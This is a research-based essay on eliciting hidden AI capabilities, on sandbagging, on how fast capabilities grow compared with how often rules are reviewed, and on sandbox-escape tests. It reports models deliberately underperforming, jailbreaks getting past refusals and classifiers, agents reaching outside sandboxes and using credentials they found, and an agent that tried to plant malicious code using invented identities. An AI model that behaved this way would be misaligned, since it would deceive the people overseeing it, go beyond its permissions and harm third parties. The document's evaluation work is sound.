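Even if developers shared every test result with the companies that use their models, each result would show only what a model did under the conditions of one test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs a task well across representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is a reasonable prompt, but including a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the skill.

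### Why a test gives a lower bound

A test score is a lower bound on capability, unless the model memorised the answers. A failure may mean only that the prompt was unclear, a tool was missing or the time limit was too short.

Testers can raise the score by improving the prompt, for example by adding worked examples or asking the model to reason step by step. They can also give the model tools to run code or look things up, or more computation so that it can work for longer or try again. Another option is fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights using far less data than the original training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that such choices mattered much more than the model version on some agent tasks.

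An average score can also be the wrong thing to measure. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because of a broken service or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. These obstacles have little to do with the ability being tested, and a determined user would get past them. In a small test, people can clear them by hand and see the best the agent can do, which is more relevant to risk than its average score.

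### Gains expressed as extra training

Ten more points on a mathematics test may be a much bigger improvement than ten more points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted gains into a common unit, training computation. Suppose a model trained with computation C scores p, and an added technique raises its score to p\*. If a model without the technique would need computation C′ to score p\*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

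One example in the survey is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, whose training took about 20 times as much computation. The gain on those tests, measured as the equivalent increase in training computation, was therefore more than 20-fold, and the fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than ninefold on many tests and needed no training, though each answer took about ten times as much computation. Most techniques in the survey had gains above fivefold.

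These figures are a problem for laws that identify risky models by their training computation. A model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations is well below the European threshold of 10²⁵. A technique with a gain of 5 would make it perform on the relevant task like a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Most gains were narrow. One kind of fine-tuning was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions and nothing on many other language tests. The costs are more certain and more worrying. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.01% of that is $5,000, so far more people can afford to improve such a model than to train one. They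 suggested a "safety buffer", much like the margin that Stelling and colleagues later recommended for capability thresholds.

### A hacking score raised for less than $36

Hacking suits this kind of research because success is usually obvious. For example, an agent can check whether it has decrypted a file and try again if it hasn't. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a small budget could improve an agent without outside expertise or help from a stronger model.

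Wei and colleagues tested an agent built on an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, using exercises from a hacking competition for high-school students. They used 36 exercises for the test and another 54 for development. Before any improvements, the agent solved an average of 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt. To improve it, they allowed eight hours of computation on an H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after failing, training the model on its own successes, and changes to the agent's workflow.

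Revising the prompt worked best. It raised the score by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to over 81%, or from about 21 exercises to at least 29. Training on only 33 of the agent's own successful runs also helped.

Part of the improvement comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from those n succeeds is 1 − (n−c choose k)/(n choose k). An agent that succeeds in 3 of 12 runs has a 25% chance with one run and about an 84% chance with five.

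Whether this is a fair measure of danger depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An attacker can work on a copied file as often as they like, but a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords allows few attempts. At this budget, most of the gain depended on being able to start again. An administrator can therefore sometimes use account lockouts, an ordinary form of access control, to reduce what elicitation achieves against a live system without knowing anything about the model.

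The study used one fairly weak model on easy exercises, so the figure will probably not be exactly 40% for other models or tasks. But it is good evidence that a test that allows one attempt with a fixed prompt can badly underestimate what a user could do with very little money.

### Larger computing budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since studied the effect of the computing budget more systematically. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It measured budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each model had ten runs at every task and could submit many answers in each run. In half the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct.

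| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget per run, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
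| HealthBench | Medical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results vary widely around the two large averages, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small largely because testers already use large token budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this line of research, reports an improvement of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million.

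On HealthBench, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of tasks on which a model reached a set standard rose from 50% to 78%. An apparent ceiling may therefore mean only that one way of spending the budget has stopped helping.

Counting the best answer can also overstate what a user would get. A person who can't tell which of ten medical answers is right gains little from having them all. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only a model's first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. The overstatement matters less for hacking, because the attacker can see which attempt worked.

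AISI tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving when the budget reached 50 million tokens. For about 8% of the exercises, models succeeded only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours when the models have 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours when they have 50 million. If a regulator had set a threshold at eight hours, the same models would have been below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

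In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted simulated attacks on a company network and an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no special technical skill to get this improvement.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. One benchmark of each kind is not enough to show that attackers generally benefit more from extra spending, but it would be unwise to assume that both sides benefit equally.

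### The model and the software around it

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write a harness for a weaker one without changing its weights. A harness is the software that prepares a model's inputs, calls tools and checks its outputs. The weaker model had to answer questions about what people in short stories know, believe and want. The stronger models could practise on 195 questions before the harness was tested on the full set of 3,900. The best harness raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, from 49% to 91%.

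Much of that improvement came from ordinary code that took over steps the small model did unreliably. On one of the four benchmarks, the best harnesses found rules that practically revealed the answers. Calling the whole improvement a hidden ability of GPT-5.4-mini would be misleading, but a user who downloaded the harness would still have a system that scores 91%.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) report an even sharper difference. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and built a system around a very small model (1.2 billion weights) to find them. The complete system found all nine. Without the system's hand-made components, the model found none that a crash test could confirm, although it pointed to the right line of code for two. They also cite a comparison in which the same model's success rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from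 20% to 80%, depending on the harness.

The parts of a harness don't contribute equally. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment in which long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points and tools raised it by 3.3, while new standing instructions on their own lowered it by 2.3.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that a system should be assessed by whoever builds the harness, a role that current regulation doesn't clearly cover. This seems right for access-control standards in particular, because a boundary has to hold against the whole system, and the developer who tested the model may never have seen the tools that a customer later connected to it.

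### Hiding a capability to see whether testers can find it

All these experiments leave the true elicitation gap unknown. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding a capability themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a model that is good at some task, such as writing code.
2. Train it to answer as well as it can when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it does not.
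3. Have testers try to restore the full performance without using the password.
4. Compare their result with the model's score when it does get the password. The difference is the elicitation gap.

The experiments applied this method to programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code and an artificial task. Fine-tuning on correct examples worked very well. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, even when these had different passwords. When testers had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, often recovered the ability too.

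Password-locked models are a stand-in for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in detecting sandbagging, run by AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify those two. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. With training and another 80 hours, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

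Recovering the hidden abilities was much easier than detecting them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Prompting and training on tasks other than the one where the model underperformed were unreliable. Fine-tuning sometimes also improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only needs to know what a model can do may not care whether it had been.

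Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained models to follow deliberate strategies of underperformance on biology and AI research tasks, and these models resisted reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries. If a model makes a good attempt once in 1,000 tries and the trainer samples eight, there is a 99.2% chance none of the eight is good, which leaves nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning on example solutions still recovered the abilities quickly.

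Researchers are also building harder test cases. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a second kind of locked model, whose answers and internal processing both change when the password is missing.

The most effective method in these experiments needs someone who can supply a correct answer. Greenblatt and colleagues accept that this method may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that the best strategy for a model may not resemble a human one, so imitating people could lower its score. Testers of AGI would face both of these conditions.

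*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a system that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a system that lacks the ability being tested. Behavioural tests then cannot set an upper limit on capability unless the system cooperates. Evidence from inside the system may help. Jang and colleagues could detect their underperforming models by adding random noise to the weights, but this method has not been tested on a model that developed the behaviour by itself.

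### Attempts to keep capabilities from being drawn out

Once developers know about a dangerous capability, they can try to stop users from reaching it. The four main methods differ in whether anything is really gone:

| Method | What happens to the capability | How researchers test its durability | What remains if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | It stays, but the model declines to use it | Search for prompts that get past the refusal, or fine-tune the model | Little, because cheap fine-tuning can undo it |
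| Input and output classifiers | It stays, and a separate program blocks requests or answers | Pay people to get forbidden answers through | Nothing, because users need not run the classifier |
| Unlearning | Developers try to erase it, but often only hide it | Fine-tune the model and see how quickly the ability returns | Often little |
| Filtering of training data | The model never learns much of the material | Train it on the missing material and see how much that takes | A good deal, until someone supplies the material |

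Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning removed a model's refusals. While the weights stay private, an attacker has to rely on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to comply. A high jailbreak success rate doesn't always mean that the model gave out dangerous knowledge. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts on each of two models. An automated judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes, but a person who read the answers found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% as successes and the person found usable harmful content in 46%. Only one person read the answers, however, and automated graders that also counted partial compliance put the rate for Claude between 2% and 12%.

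Classifiers are programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. Some read the model's internal activity as well as its text, as Shah and colleagues describe. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, reported that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and none of them found a single method that drew out detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. But in a public challenge soon afterwards, four participants got through all the levels. This suggests that classifiers make misuse much harder without making it impossible. They also have to judge intentions from text, and an engineer looking for flaws in the retailer's payment software may send the same request as a thief with a copy of that software.

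Unlearning would be the best solution if it worked, because there would be nothing left to draw out. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it had "so far remained elusive technically" and might also damage useful abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues point to growing evidence that many of the methods only hide a capability. A sensible test is how quickly the model relearns it. If a few examples bring the capability back, the model was not learning it from scratch, and the developer should treat it as still present.

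The strongest evidence that a capability can actually be removed comes from filtering training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Because the missing knowledge was never in the weights, this protection survives the release of the weights better than the other three methods do.

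But filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt or a search tool provided it. An agent with internet access might regain much of what the filter removed, unless its permissions blocked access to that material. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can leave out documents about a pathogen, but can hardly leave out everything that helps a model find software flaws without making it worse at programming. The tested models also had only 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and a much larger model might work out more of what is missing.

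### What a rule can require

Regulators can demand much better elicitation than a single test with a fixed prompt. They could require evaluators to publish the tools, the budget and the number of attempts, and to report whether the score was still rising when they stopped. They could also require fine-tuning on correct examples, which recovered hidden abilities when prompting did not. The European code already calls for state-of-the-art methods, and these experiments help show what "state-of-the-art" should mean.

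Redwood Research argues that such tests can put an upper limit on the risk from a particular group of people. If a team of 100 full-time contractors can't get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists probably can't either, because they probably have less skill and time. But no team can stand in for everyone who might publish a new technique over the next few years, so developers need to repeat the tests as techniques improve. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secure and can still restrict the model. If a new technique makes a model dangerous after its weights are already public, the developer can't recall the copies.

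A safety margin covers some of the remaining gap, and past experiments give an idea of its size. Wei and colleagues gained at least 23 points for less than $36, while larger budgets added about 12 points on FrontierMath. A margin of 25 points would have covered both gains, but not the 42 points that Qian and colleagues gained with a harness or the 60-point difference between harnesses that Riegler and colleagues cite. A margin wide enough for every known case would place many harmless models under strict controls, and the next technique might still exceed it.

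An evaluator can certify that a named team, with stated tools and a stated budget, did not get a model past a threshold, but cannot rule out that someone else will.

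## Measurements of capability growth against the pace of standards

Even a thorough test goes out of date when the developer releases a better model. Standards bodies, legislators and companies review their rules on a schedule, and several groups now estimate how fast models improve. Together, the schedules and estimates give a rough idea of how much models' measured abilities grow between reviews.

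### How fast measured abilities grow

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the length of task that AI agents can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR gives each agent over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs at each. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

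P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of similar length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. An agent with a two-hour horizon can therefore succeed every time at some two-hour tasks, possibly including harmful ones.

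In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. An older, smaller set of tasks had given 165.3 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current figure as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158.

That trend comes from models that are now fairly old. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which it added in February 2026, was already at about 12 hours. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers who checked apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

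AISI tracks hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.

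Gradual improvement can take an agent from almost never completing an attack to usually completing it. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row. An agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. This improvement can look like a sudden jump to someone who watches only whether a particular barrier holds.

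A third measure is efficiency at AI research. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the model under test designs experiments on eight open-ended research problems, and the same separate coding agent runs them for every model. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computation counts as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

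But the final scores on the same problems doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures can be right, because a model that needs 10 hours of computation to reach a score that used to need 40 is four times as efficient, but its score may improve little in the other 30. The three-month figure is also based on less than a year of data, and its confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months.

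Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several measures clearly accelerated after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It cautions that progress may have accelerated less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Most of the work people would give an AGI is hard to check in this way.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

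The main public evidence of capability growth is an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

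In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers accelerate their own R&D. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence, but METR's judgement still deserves some weight, partly because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

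Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI's acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions: the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company conceded in a private version, which METR read, that it might plausibly have exceeded that factor, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably crossed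 it already.

The company's public position moved from below a factor of two to the edge of the threshold in about three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the mid-July models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

### How much changes between reviews

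Formal standards change much more slowly than this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically takes about three years to develop a standard and reviews it at least every five years. NIST published the fourth revision of its security catalogue in April 2013 and the fifth in September 2020, more than seven years later, with smaller updates between and since. Rules written for AI have shorter intervals: six months for reports on the most capable models under the European code, and a year for developers' frameworks under California's SB 53.

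If a quantity doubles every d months and somebody reviews the rules every r months, the quantity grows between reviews by a factor of 2^(r/d). The European and Californian intervals give these results:

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task, from METR | 129 days | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments, from *TasteVal* | 3.0 months | 4 times | 16 times |
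| Final score on the same experiments | 14.6 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |

The uncertainty grows over longer periods. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is consistent with growth of about 5 to 11 times in a year. The interval for experimental efficiency is consistent with growth of 5 to 133 times, which is too wide a range to plan with.

Over ISO's five years, a 129-day doubling time would multiply the task length by about 18,000. Starting from 12-hour tasks, models would reach tasks that take a person more than a century of full-time work. This is not a forecast, since no measured trend covers tasks anywhere near that long. But a committee that writes a five-year rule around the abilities of today's models is assuming that those abilities will hardly change, and it has even less evidence for that.

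If progress speeds up enough to halve the doubling time, the growth between reviews is squared, so 7.1 times in a year becomes about 51 times. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound. In her simple model, researchers' labour and computation for experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, so finding them two to three times as fast with the same computation would take four to nine times as much labour. If AI already supplies that much, better AI should supply more. The model leaves out a lot, and METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Still, a standards body would be unwise to assume that the doubling time will not get shorter.

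### Why a higher score is not proportionally more danger

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale of measurement. No benchmark has units that always represent the same amount of extra ability, the way each degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. Scores can usually rank models, but they are much worse at showing how far apart the models are, so a sevenfold increase in task length does not make a model seven times as dangerous.

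Danger also depends on how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Suppose that breaking out of the retailer's sandbox is a 40-hour task. Raising the agent's horizon from one hour to seven hardly changes the risk of escape, but raising it from seven hours to 50, about the same growth factor, probably means the sandbox no longer works. The horizon may not matter if the agent can already do harm with permitted actions, as it did when it installed a carelessly written or malicious package.

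### Which rules go out of date

Rules that depend on assumptions about skill become outdated as capabilities grow. A list of forbidden commands relies on the agent not finding an unlisted command with the same effect. A 30-day deadline for installing a security fix relies on attackers usually needing longer than that to exploit the flaw. Human review of an agent's code relies on the reviewer being able to spot hidden problems, which gets harder as the code gets longer and cleverer.

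Some rules go out of date faster than others. Some developers monitor models by reading the reasoning they write down, which helps only if the model needs to write it down. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that models can handle this way has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. On that evidence, a yearly review may be adequate for a rule about written reasoning but far too slow for one about the length of attack an agent can carry out.

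Some access-control rules do not depend on how capable the model is. If a computer has no network connection, no program on it can use one. An agent that never receives the password to the payment system cannot leak it, and a $500 daily limit on refunds is the same for every model. But the claim that a system follows such a rule can weaken as models improve. A model that is better at hacking is more likely to find a forgotten wireless card, or a flaw that lets it into the payment system without a password. Withholding the password therefore works best when the agent also cannot reach the payment system.

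A standard revised every five years can require that agents have only the connections and credentials they need, and that somebody checks this regularly. Lists of threats, deadlines for fixes and assumptions about attackers belong in separate documents that a small group can revise within weeks.

### Margins, triggers and checks during long tasks

A safety margin can allow for both capability growth and weak testing. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and wants stronger safeguards in place before any of them can do eight-hour tasks. At METR's doubling time, the length of task a model can do grows by a factor of 2.7 between tests, so the company must act when a model reaches 8 ÷ 2.7, or about three hours. If the testers' small computing budget also makes them underestimate task length by a factor of seven, as in AISI's comparison of budgets, the threshold falls to about 26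 minutes. Leading models passed that level long ago. A margin that covers both problems would put nearly every useful model under the strictest controls, so margins can only be a partial solution.

Another option is to review the rules whenever capability grows by a set amount, rather than on fixed dates. If capability doubles every d months, a company that wants a review after each k-fold increase needs one every d × log₂(k) months. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a trigger of this kind, a fourfold increase in computing power. The advantage is that reviews automatically become more frequent if progress speeds up.

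Somebody has to measure the change promptly, but METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and doesn't test every model. The measure may also have an upper limit, as METR's does at 16 hours. And the company that runs the test may have reasons to treat a result of 1.97 as below a threshold of two. Anthropic's threshold counts expected progress as well as observed progress, which is worth copying because a trigger that requires proof will often fire after the new model is already running inside the company.

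The retailer cannot measure any of this, but it can use a cruder rule and review the agent's permissions whenever the agent gets a new model or tool. Suppliers would then have to announce changes that leave the interface the same.

Long tasks need their own checks because an agent's situation can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose the retailer asks its agent to rebuild the sales system over three days. By the third day, the agent may have read the whole code base, written its own tools, and used far more computation than any tester allowed. The administrator's approval on the first morning did not cover that combination. The retailer could make the agent's permissions expire after a set amount of time or computation, and have a person or a separate program review what the agent has gathered before renewing them. Frequent interruptions cost money, so the retailer might reserve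 them for agents that can reach both customer data and the outside world.

### How long gating the leading models can help

A developer can also gain time by restricting who uses a new model, but only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how long that takes for hacking, using an index of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

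AISI's estimates are similar. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, did about as well on three new ranges as a closed model from June. On general ability the gap is shorter for the same model, at 93 days, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, by the calculation of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

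If a developer gives a new model only to vetted defenders in January, the defenders therefore have until about July or August to find and fix flaws before anyone can run a comparable open-weight model with its safeguards removed. California's yearly review would come too late to affect that period, and an ISO committee that started work in January would still have more than two years to go. The developer would gain little by restricting its own model for longer, because the open-weight model comes from a different developer.

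These are averages over a set of tests, and a particular dangerous skill may spread sooner. Outsiders can also improve an open-weight model cheaply after its release. But the developer may have had the closed model for some time before anyone else could use it, which gives the people whose systems are at risk more time to prepare if the developer warns them.

According to AISI, the lag also gives advance notice of when the abilities of leading models will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. If the best closed model could defeat the retailer's sandbox in December 2026, the retailer has until about the middle of 2027 to repair it.

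## Tests of whether agents respect a weak boundary

A hole in a sandbox does harm only if the agent goes through it. Whether the agent does so depends on its ability to get out and on its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the chance.

The chance that an agent escapes is roughly the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that it would find a way out if it tried. Suppose the retailer's present agent has a 25% chance of trying and a 1% chance of succeeding if it does, which gives a 0.25% chance of escape. A more capable model with a 1% chance of trying and a 50% chance of succeeding would have a 0.5% chance of escape, twice that of the present agent, even though it is 25 times less likely to try.

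Researchers usually measure either an agent's ability to escape or its propensity to do so, and hold the other fixed. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench measures ability by testing whether agents can break out of a container, a common lightweight sandbox. A hardened virtual machine around the container keeps the test safe. Anthropic's Siren makes escape easy and measures propensity.

### Anthropic's Siren evaluation

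*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside them. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren combines 26 weakened sandboxes with ordinary software tasks to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The bait is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. Some prompts add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure, but none gives the model permission to leave. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one, so the agent never reaches a real outside system.

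Siren separates three kinds of behaviour. Suppose the retailer's agent has to repair a nightly sales report but lacks a password, and a fault in its sandbox exposes a folder on the host computer. If the agent opens the folder, it has reached outside the sandbox. If it logs in with a password from the folder, it has used outside material. The login also counts as misaligned use if no reasonable reading of the task allowed it.

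Anthropic tested six Claude models in 1,700 scenarios without its products' safeguards. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) reached outside the boundary in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but made misaligned use of outside material in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The misaligned-use rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. A separate escape evaluation with over 1,800 scenarios showed a similar drop, with Mythos 5 using outside material in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5.

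An agent can cross the boundary of a badly built sandbox without misconduct, for example while searching for the cause of a fault. But a sandbox meant to keep customer records away from the agent has failed as soon as the agent reads them. The figure of 21% to 32% therefore matters as much for containment as the far smaller one.

The wording of the task affected these rates far more than pressure did. The table combines those results with the effects of possible remedies that Anthropic tested. A fall in points is subtracted from the rate, so a 20-point fall takes 30% to 10%, whereas a 68% relative fall takes 30% to just under 10%.

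| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 points |
| Remove text that grants broad authority over the machine, or that asks for a thorough search and an account of it | Down 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its boundary | Down 68% to 96%, relative to the original rate |
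| Give the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Down 7 to 33 points |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Down to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's products, checks an agent's actions before they run. In replays of recorded cases of misaligned use, it blocked 96% to 100%, according to *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026). With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026).

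Even zero failures in 1,700 independent scenarios would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about one in 570. These scenarios share 26 sandboxes, so they are less informative than independent ones would be.

Anthropic is not sure why the newer models did so much better. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training on tasks with explicit boundaries may have helped. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that the newer models may have held back because they suspected a test.

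### Agents with open internet access

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise that showed how agents behave when there is no barrier. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

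The agents exceeded the scope of their task through a connection that AISI had chosen to provide. No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to, and the virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance, not on any technical barrier.

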